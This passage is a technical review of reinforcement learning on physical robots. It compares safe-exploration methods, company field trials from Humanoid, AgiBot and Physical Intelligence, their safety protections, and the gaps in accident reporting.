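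For the physical trials, the researchers added a safety filter that limited the hand's kinetic energy. Twelve healthy participants each took part in 30 handovers. The force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons in every handover and below 7 newtons in 95 per cent of them. The robot did not learn during these trials, so they tested only a finished policy.

Under the spring model used for collision limits, the energy limit does not guarantee that the force stays below 50 newtons, although Mulkana and colleagues say it does. The limit of 0.30 joules allows a moving mass of 0.93 kilograms to reach 0.8 metres per second. At that speed, the force would be about 133 newtons, using the hand's stiffness and mass from the collision table. A force of 10 newtons corresponds to only 6 centimetres per second. The learned policy probably slowed the hand well below the filter's limit, although the real palm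 and gripper may also have been softer than the model assumes.

The physical trials did not test an ordinary policy behind the same filter, so they cannot show how much the safety training contributed. The participants also helped, because they had been told to be cautious and some moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup. In a separate test of 30 reaching movements, only half ended within a centimetre of the target. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to the filter, which suppressed small corrections near the target.

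### When safety costs performance

Safety measures reduce performance when the dangerous behaviour is also the most rewarding. On Half-Cheetah, the two constrained methods earned about 28 per cent less reward than SafeExplorer, with similarly few falls. ContactRL's simulated policies earned the most reward when force did not count. In the same tests, the Lagrangian method was as safe as ContactRL but took 1.08 seconds to reach the hand, compared with 0.50 for ContactRL.

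Avoiding harm can also improve performance, because a violation often ends the task and cuts the robot's practice short. Ordinary PPO scored 259 points on Ant, where falls kept ending its episodes early, while both constrained methods scored more than four times as much. The da Vinci robot likewise had to start a new attempt whenever it touched an obstacle.

Force measurements can have a similar benefit. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated UR5e arm to push a block to a target. Without force or touch sensing, the arm learned to roll the block or shove it so that it slid the rest of the way. Both behaviours depended on the exact friction in the simulator. With rewards based on force and touch, the arm learned faster and succeeded more often, both in simulation and in ten physical tests of each strategy.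 The physical tests counted any collision as a failure, so part of the improvement in success is an improvement in safety.

Learning can also slow down because the robot spends time staying safe instead of practising the task. In SafeExplorer's runs on Ant, the recovery policy controlled 27.6 per cent of training steps. SafeExplorer still learned more than PPO despite the lost practice. On an easier task, a robot might learn faster without protection that intervenes so often.

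A restricted set of actions can also limit what a robot learns, though this drawback is less visible. SLAC's second policy can only combine movements that the decoder can already produce, so it may never learn a delicate grip that was missing from the simulation. Full joint control would make that grip possible, but SERL had full control and learned none of the four tasks in the time available. The restriction clearly helped a robot with 50 minutes to practise, but it might become a disadvantage over months of use. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín suggest adjusting the decoder during later learning for finer tasks.

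The case for ordinary learning is therefore strongest when engineers can build safety into the actions, the speed limits or the hardware. Lin and colleagues limited their arm to 0.1 metres per second and stopped it when the torque was too high, whatever the policy had learned. But SLAC's actions were safe because an earlier stage of RL penalised harm. Its success supports doing safety-aware training in simulation rather than leaving it out.

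### What the experiments leave out

These studies don't include the comparison that would be most useful to a manufacturer. An ordinary policy and a safety-trained policy would run on the same physical robot, with the same speed limits, force limits and emergency stop, while researchers counted injuries, damage, interventions and completed tasks. Without this comparison, nobody can say how much constrained training adds to conventional protection.

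Only ContactRL involved contact with people, and its participants were healthy adults who knew what the robot was about to do. A child may grab the gripper, and a frail person may lean on it. Tests with simulated people would not show how the robot handles such contact unless the simulated people reacted as real people do. The safety measures may also change how people behave, since someone who has seen a robot stop many times may reach in front of it without looking.

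Most of the experiments also count violations without weighing their severity. In SafeExplorer, a fall onto an empty floor counts as much as one that would crush a hand. Recovery RL and SafeExplorer end the episode at the first violation, so they do not measure the damage that follows. Rare accidents are unlikely to appear in the results. None of the 360 handovers exceeded 10 newtons, but even if they were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The evidence is weaker than that because the trials were repeated with the same 12 people.

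The physical experiments also did not follow any robot that kept learning for weeks while its parts aged and its surroundings changed. SLAC's two table tasks produced no unsafe events in a combined 100 minutes of learning, which is compatible with a true rate of almost two an hour. SafeExplorer's runs on Half-Cheetah and Ant each represented about 111 hours of robot time, but they were simulated, so the gears did not wear out.

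## What companies report from robots that learn at work

Companies now train robots on production tasks for days at a time, much longer than most laboratory trials. Their reports help show whether working robots need RL, and what protects people and machines while the robots practise. Both answers depend on where the robot works. At a company's own test site, trained staff watch the robot, put objects back and can end a run. A customer's factory or warehouse also has trained workers, but the robot has to handle whatever goods arrive. A home has no supervisors, and its layout changes without notice. Most of the published evidence on RL with physical robots comes from test sites.

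Robots still usually learn new tasks by imitation. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) call supervised fine-tuning the default way to adapt a VLA to a particular robot or task. A model that has already learned from many robots trains further on demonstrations of the new task. They write that RL from deployed robots has only recently become practical at scale. RL is better established for balance and walking. Figure used it for its walking controller, and Humanoid, which builds humanoid robots for factories and warehouses, uses it for whole-body control. The disagreement is over whether robots also need RL to handle objects.

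### Why copying people might not be enough

The company Humanoid wants its robots to succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, at human speed or faster. Its paper *KinetIQ Ascend* argues that imitation alone cannot achieve this, partly because a policy that copies people also copies their pace. Replaying the policy's movements faster does not work, because the gripper still needs the same time to close, so the arm starts to pull back before the gripper has a firm hold.

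The second reason is rare failures. Demonstrations show a robot what to do but teach it little about the consequences of a mistake. A policy can also learn the wrong cue if the demonstrators relied on something the robot's cameras do not show. It may follow a visible detail that happened to accompany what they relied on, and fail when the two no longer occur together.

One way to correct a robot's mistakes is human-gated dataset aggregation (HG-DAgger), in which a person takes over when the robot is about to fail and the policy then learns to copy the correction. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops VLAs, doubt that this is enough. They argue that taking over disrupts a running robot, that even experts correct it inconsistently, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as overall speed.

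Speed is a much weaker reason to use RL in a home than in a factory. Delays cost a factory money, but few families would mind if a robot took 20 minutes to unload the dishwasher instead of 10. A faster arm is also more dangerous because it hits harder. Reducing rare failures is a reason to use RL in both places, although more demonstrations or corrections might reduce them without RL.

### Days of practice at Humanoid

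Humanoid trained its two-armed robots on three tasks, starting each time from a policy learned by imitation. In machine feeding, the robot picks steel bearing rings out of a cluttered bin and puts them on a conveyor. In item handover, it picks an item from a tote (a large open box) and gives it to a person. In tote handling, it lifts a tote off a table with both arms.

| Task | Robot time | Output per hour | Success | Average duration |
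|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine feeding | About 5 days | 291 to 412 rings | 60% to 67% of grasps | 27.2 to 19.5 seconds |
| Item handover | About 3 days | Up 85% | 80% to 98% | Down 35% |
| Tote handling | About 4 days | 122 to 279 totes | 77.6% to 98.9% | 22.9 to 12.8 seconds |

The robot earned a reward for completing the task and lost some for easily detected errors such as a missed grasp. Later rewards counted for less, which encouraged it to work faster. Humanoid also raised the playback speed of the robot's movements in steps. In one run, the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 when the speed rose by a quarter, then recovered with practice. Humanoid repeated these increases, with practice after each, until the policy ran at 1.5 times its original speed. Jumping straight to that speed would have lowered the reward too far for RL to recover.

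Much of the improvement comes from speed. In tote handling, an average attempt took 44 per cent less time, which alone would raise output by 79 per cent. The higher success rate raises it by another 27 per cent, and the two gains multiply to give the increase from 122 to 279. In machine feeding, the robot moved about 2.2 rings per cycle before and after training, so nearly all of the gain came from shorter cycles.

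Humanoid compared each trained policy with a frozen copy of an earlier one, which controlled about 10 per cent of the attempts on the same equipment during training. Because conditions drift, a policy's reward can rise without any learning. In one run, the reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the frozen policy's reward rose just as much. Every gain in the table is relative to a frozen policy that ran over the same period.

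This comparison is a good test of whether the extra training helped, but it does not show that RL was necessary, because the frozen policy received no further training. A fairer baseline would have been trained on corrections or more demonstrations collected over the same three to five days.

The training also improved some skills that the robot had not practised. Humanoid applied RL only to picking rings, yet the robot could transfer them to the conveyor at the higher speed. In item handover it practised only with water bottles, but output rose by 40 per cent for snack cans and 13 per cent for small soft bags. This is encouraging for home robots, which cannot practise with every object, but the smaller gain for bags suggests that practice carries over less well to objects that need a different grip.

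Humanoid also trains policies in digital copies of its workstations, where they now routinely reach 100 per cent success. In one comparison, the reward on the physical robot had followed the simulated curve up to that point in the run, and the company concludes that more time on the robot will close the remaining gap. That conclusion is an extrapolation, and it may not hold because the simulation may leave out some of the rarest failures.

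At 12.8 seconds per attempt, the tote robot makes about 280 attempts an hour. A failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts occurs about 27 times in four days, often enough for RL to learn from it. An accident that happens once in a million attempts would occur about once every five months. RL can therefore make a robot much more reliable even if the robot never experiences the accidents that matter most during training.

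### Protecting a robot while it explores

Collisions and large forces are routine in Humanoid's work, and exploration adds to them because some of the new actions cause damage. The company's protections take effect in this order:

1. Compliance: the arm yields, but only until a joint reaches the end of its range, after which the structure of the robot takes the load. A stiffer arm is less likely to reach that point but absorbs less of the impact.
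2. Wrist-force threshold: a sensor measures the force and twisting at the wrist, and the robot stops what it is doing when the reading exceeds a safe limit.
3. Rapid reverse motion: the robot replays its most recent commands backwards to pull the arm away, which Humanoid compares to a reflex response to pain.
4. Episode termination: the attempt ends, so the robot cannot earn the reward for completing the task.

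Finally, the policy has to learn to avoid the trigger. If each second of delay reduces the reward by 1 per cent, a careful lift that takes 15 seconds and always succeeds is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. A hasty lift takes 10 seconds but exceeds the force limit 20 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.72. The policy therefore learns to lift carefully, and Humanoid reports that force stops became less frequent during training.

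By the same calculation, if the hasty lift exceeds the force limit only 2 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.89 and becomes the better choice. In this example, saving five seconds is worth up to a 4.9 per cent risk of a force stop. The threshold still stops the arm each time, but termination works like a fixed penalty, and the weakness is that nothing in the reward limits how often dangerous contact occurs.

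Humanoid designed these measures mainly to prevent breakage. A wrist sensor does not detect a collision at the elbow, and it can react only after contact begins. The reverse motion retraces a path that was clear a moment earlier, but a person could have stepped into it since. The company does not give the force threshold in newtons, so readers cannot compare it with the limits for contact with people, even though one of the three tasks ends with a person taking an object from the robot's hand.

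### RL on long tasks and on precise ones

A robot that spills tea after four minutes may have gone wrong when it first picked up the pot. RL has to trace such a failure back to the action that caused it. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 16 two-armed robots from AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer. The robots shared one policy. Four restocked groceries, three brewed tea, three made fruit juice, three mixed cocktails and three packed shoes.

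The policy first learned from recordings, including demonstrations, earlier attempts and deliberate exploration of ways to fail. The robots then practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. A person could take over when an attempt needed correction. The only reward came at the end of a successful attempt, so a separate network learned to estimate the chance of success from each situation. It kept a range of estimates instead of a single average so that a few successes among many failures would still affect the policy.

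The table gives average scores on the four grocery tasks and the four long ones. RECAP is an RL method from Physical Intelligence.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| New method, recordings only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| New method, with practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

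RL helped most on the long tasks, where it also cut the average time by about 24 seconds compared with the policy trained only on demonstrations. Evaluators gave each step of a long task one point, or half a point if the robot needed a second try or made a minor mistake, so a robot could score well without completing the task flawlessly, for example if it spilled something.

The choice of RL algorithm mattered as much as the decision to use RL. When Wang and colleagues replaced the range of estimates with a single value, the score on long tasks after practice fell from 0.91 to 0.78, close to the scores of RECAP and HG-DAgger.

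RECAP takes a simpler approach to the same problem. A value network predicts how much longer the robot will need to finish. If it predicts 60 seconds, and then 40 after 10 seconds of movement, those actions put the robot 10 seconds ahead of expectations. RECAP labels actions as good if their advantage over expectations exceeds a threshold, and it labels every human correction as good. It trains the policy on both good and bad actions with their labels, then prompts the policy with the "good" label to produce good actions.

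Amin and colleagues used RECAP for folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Spilling the coffee or dropping the filter holder counted as a failure, so the reward covered some kinds of harm, but only as part of the task score.

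Other jobs depend on a few seconds of precise contact. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, let a VLA handle most of a task and used RL only for the hardest part. They tested this on driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. The VLA itself stays fixed. It summarises what it perceives in a short list of numbers, the RL token, and proposes the next fifth of a second of movement. A much smaller network adjusts the proposal to maximise

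estimated value − β × (distance from the VLA's proposal)²

where β determines how closely the robot must follow the VLA. This keeps exploration near movements that people have demonstrated, although it does not forbid any particular force or speed.

Before RL, the researchers collected 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations for each task. The robots then practised for 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced 15 minutes to 5 hours of data. Success on the screw task rose from 20 to 65 per cent. The robots completed the hardest part of each task up to three times as fast.

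Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports a median time on the Ethernet cable task of 66 control steps after RL (1.3 seconds at 50 steps a second), compared with 146 (2.9 seconds) for human operators and 228 (4.6 seconds) for the original VLA. This is good evidence that RL can make a robot faster than the people who provided the demonstrations.

The robot achieved this partly by pressing on the connector and wiggling it, which nobody had demonstrated. This tactic is useful with a plug but could break a glass, and the reward did not count force. A robot that discovers new ways to finish a task can find ones that cause damage, which is a reason to limit force separately.

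All this practice required human help. In the RL Token experiments, people judged success, corrected the robot and decided when RL should take control. Training on the Ethernet cable task took two hours, of which 15 minutes yielded robot data and the rest went to resets and other overhead.

### Whether corrections work as well as RL

AgiBot's *SOP* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it uses both HG-DAgger and RECAP with the same system, which collects experience from several robots, updates one shared policy and sends it back to them. The researchers had invented neither method, so they had less reason to favour one.

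Ten robots trained for three hours on restocking groceries, folding laundry and assembling boxes. With HG-DAgger, which learns from human corrections, they succeeded in 94 per cent of grocery trials, 96 per cent of laundry trials and 98 per cent of box trials, the best results in the study. RECAP also improved under SOP but did less well, especially with groceries. The researchers explain that the robot has to recognise many products, and accurate value estimates for all of them are hard to learn in a short time. A correction directly shows the robot what to do with the product in front of it.

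The comparison is limited because the researchers had to adapt RECAP to several tasks at once, which it was not designed for. In a check without SOP, the adapted version succeeded in 80 per cent of trials on one grocery task, compared with 86 per cent for a version trained on that task alone. On another, both succeeded in 75 per cent. RECAP might still do better with more time.

SOP also tested whether more demonstrations would be enough. A policy trained on half of the original data received 80 more hours of demonstrations, which raised its success rate only from 57.6 to 61.2 per cent. Three hours of practice with corrections raised a similar policy's success rate from 57.1 to 80.0 per cent. The difference is plausible because corrections address mistakes the robot makes. The result supports learning from the robot's own attempts, but the method was still imitation learning.

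Using more robots made learning faster but required more practice in total. One robot took about 174 minutes to reach 80 per cent success, while four took about 72. Together, the four used 287 robot-minutes, about 65 per cent more. A larger fleet saves the company time but may expose people to more hours of imperfect behaviour.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) challenges RL in a different way. Its method, FERT, copies the robots' own successful attempts. When a robot fails, a program searches for similar moments in successful attempts and trains the policy on those moments more often. People judge each attempt and reset the scene, but they provide no demonstrations or corrections after the initial training.

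The researchers compared the methods on five tasks, including folding clothes, assembling a stool and packing a phone with its accessories. They tested each policy 120 times per task on two robots that had not contributed to the training.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36.3% |
| HG-DAgger, the starting point for the methods below | 81.0% |
| RL Token | 85.0% |
| RECAP | 85.8% |
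| FERT | 97.3% |

FERT did better than people controlling the robots remotely, who averaged 80.6 per cent. But it had an advantage over RL Token and RECAP in the comparison, because it learned from 16 to 96 robots, depending on the task, while RL Token used one robot and RECAP had only one round of improvement. With eight robots, FERT made the policy worse on two tasks.

FERT also has features of both imitation and RL. The robots act on their own, a person scores the result, and the policy shifts towards what worked. That fits the broad definition of RL as improvement by trial and error, even though the update itself copies recorded actions. The distinction matters little for safety, because a robot that practises alone can drop, squeeze or hit something whether its policy then learns from a value estimate or by copying its best attempts.

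HG-DAgger gives people more control because they can step in when they expect a failure. But it requires close supervision, and as the number of robots grew, its results levelled off on two tasks and declined on a third. The researchers suggest that limited human attention may be one cause. Xu and colleagues found that corrections matched RL's success rate on the Ethernet task but not its speed.

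RL is thus most clearly better when a robot has to work faster than people or trace a late failure to an early mistake. For reliability alone, the evidence is mixed, and HG-DAgger achieved some of the best results. All these methods benefited from the robot's own attempts, so the case for learning on hardware is stronger than the case for RL in particular.

### Robots at customer sites

Companies have published less evidence from customer sites about RL than about imitation. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) covers AgiBot's first use of RL on an active production line, a pilot at Longcheer Technology. AgiBot claims that its robots learned new skills in tens of minutes, coped with small changes in part position, and completed 100 per cent of tasks over extended operation.

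The article doesn't give the number of attempts, so the perfect record may come from too few to reveal rare failures. It also describes the conditions as "near-production", so they may have been easier than normal work.

Physical Intelligence (2026) describes two companies whose robots do paid work after supervised fine-tuning, without RL. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack orders in warehouses across the United States. When Physical Intelligence included data from Weave's robots in the model's training before fine-tuning, remote staff had to help half as often per load of laundry.

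One of Ultra's robots worked a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. If that is a share of working time, as in Weave's charts, people controlled the robot remotely for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Imitation can therefore support a useful business when someone is available to help. RL becomes more attractive if a company wants fewer helpers, though more corrections could also reduce the need for help.

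The robots that Amin and colleagues trained with RECAP assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. This shows that a policy improved by RL can do useful work, but not that the robot needed to keep exploring once it was in service.

Humanoid plans to let robots keep learning at customers' sites, counting each intervention by a supervisor as a failure the robot should learn to avoid. This would provide a training signal with little extra effort, but it could also reward the wrong behaviour, because a robot would not be penalised for a dangerous motion it made while the supervisor was busy elsewhere.

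Frequent policy updates are also hard to reconcile with the standards for shared spaces, which call for repeated collision tests. In AgiBot's 16-robot experiment, the robots received a new policy every 50 training steps.

### Robots in homes

Robots that handle household objects have begun to work in homes. Weave said in February 2026 that its robots were folding laundry for customers in homes and laundromats, and that it was shipping to new customers every week. It did not say how many homes had a robot, and its published results come from a laundromat. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers are far more common, but most do not pick things up. These accounts do not establish which other robots that handle objects were in homes by late 2026.

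Data from Weave's robots can improve a later version of the model, but neither Weave nor Physical Intelligence describes a robot that explores by trial and error in a customer's home.

Amin and colleagues also tested their laundry robot in a home that was new to it, where it folded unfamiliar items for more than two hours without interruption. The policy had already learned from RL, and RECAP updates it between rounds of data collection, so the test shows that the robot could work in an unfamiliar home but does not show that it learned there.

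AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* (2026) opens with the idea of a robot that makes tea, juice and cocktails in its owner's kitchen, but describes learning across many homes as a future possibility. The 16 robots in the study practised with trained people nearby.

A company could improve household robots without letting them explore in homes. Robots in customers' homes would run a fixed policy and record their failures. The company would recreate those situations at a test site or in simulation, train a new policy there and check it before sending it to the robots. This would be slower than learning in the home, and some conditions would be hard to reproduce. But it would keep the drops, jams and resets of early practice away from children, and it would require no new theory of safe exploration.

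### Levels of protection and missing accident counts

None of these companies describes constrained training or guaranteed safe learning. Humanoid's system, which uses external limits, is the clearest example of safety-aware RL. The other companies mainly describe people who watch the robots and take over. The table classifies the systems by the protections in their published accounts, although the robots may also have built-in limits that the accounts do not mention.

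| System | Protection during learning | Level |
|---|---|---|
| KinetIQ Ascend | Compliance, force threshold, reverse motion, termination | External limits |
| Learning while Deploying | People can take over | No separate automatic limit described |
| SOP | People can take over | No separate automatic limit described |
| RECAP | Experts monitor some attempts | No separate automatic limit described |
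| RL Token | People can take over; actions stay close to the VLA's | No separate automatic limit described |
| FERT | Operators monitor safety | No separate automatic limit described |
| Longcheer pilot | Not described | Unknown |

A person who takes over from the robot provides some of the protection of an external limit, but reacts more slowly. If the supervisor needs half a second to react, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels another 25 centimetres. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety and call for adding it.

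Neither Humanoid nor the article on the Longcheer pilot gives counts of injuries, damage or near misses, though Humanoid does report a declining trend in force stops. The main results for Learning while Deploying, SOP, RECAP and RL Token cover success and speed, and Weave and Ultra report how often people have to help. Success, speed and the need for help could all improve even if the robots hit people more often.

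FERT comes with the most detailed record of breakdowns. On one day of training, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours, and the researchers recorded 30 faults on 22 robots. Of these, 19 began with computers or networks, nine with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors, and two with robots that were not ready to start. The faults took up 1.3 per cent of the robots' time, but that figure measures lost work, not danger. Operators also reset the scenes, and if each attempt required one reset, they had nearly 10,000 occasions that day to reach into a robot's workspace.

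The reported runs are too short to show how rare serious injuries are. Humanoid's runs took about 12 days of robot time, or 288 hours if they were continuous. Adding AgiBot's 60 robot-hours, SOP's 30 in its main experiment and the 660 from the FERT run gives about 1,040 hours. Even if nobody had been hurt in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one injury every 350 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. The German accident rate, roughly two a year for every 1,000 robots, is thousands of times lower.

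Most of these reports also come from companies that sell robots or the models that control them. These companies choose which tasks and runs to publish, and may leave out failed pilots. Humanoid picked tasks that a robot repeats at a fixed station, and for machine feeding it applied RL to the stage where a program could judge success. Both choices make learning easier than it would be in a kitchen.

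Researchers also tend to find that their own method works best. Wang and colleagues favour their form of RL, Xu and colleagues favour RL Token, and the FERT study favours FERT over both RL methods it tested. AgiBot's publications partly offset this bias, because SOP reports better results from corrections than from RL and the later work reports the opposite. Humanoid's frozen policy and the FERT study's separate test robots also make their results more convincing. But these checks concern how well the robots worked, and no similar check exists for how safely they learned.
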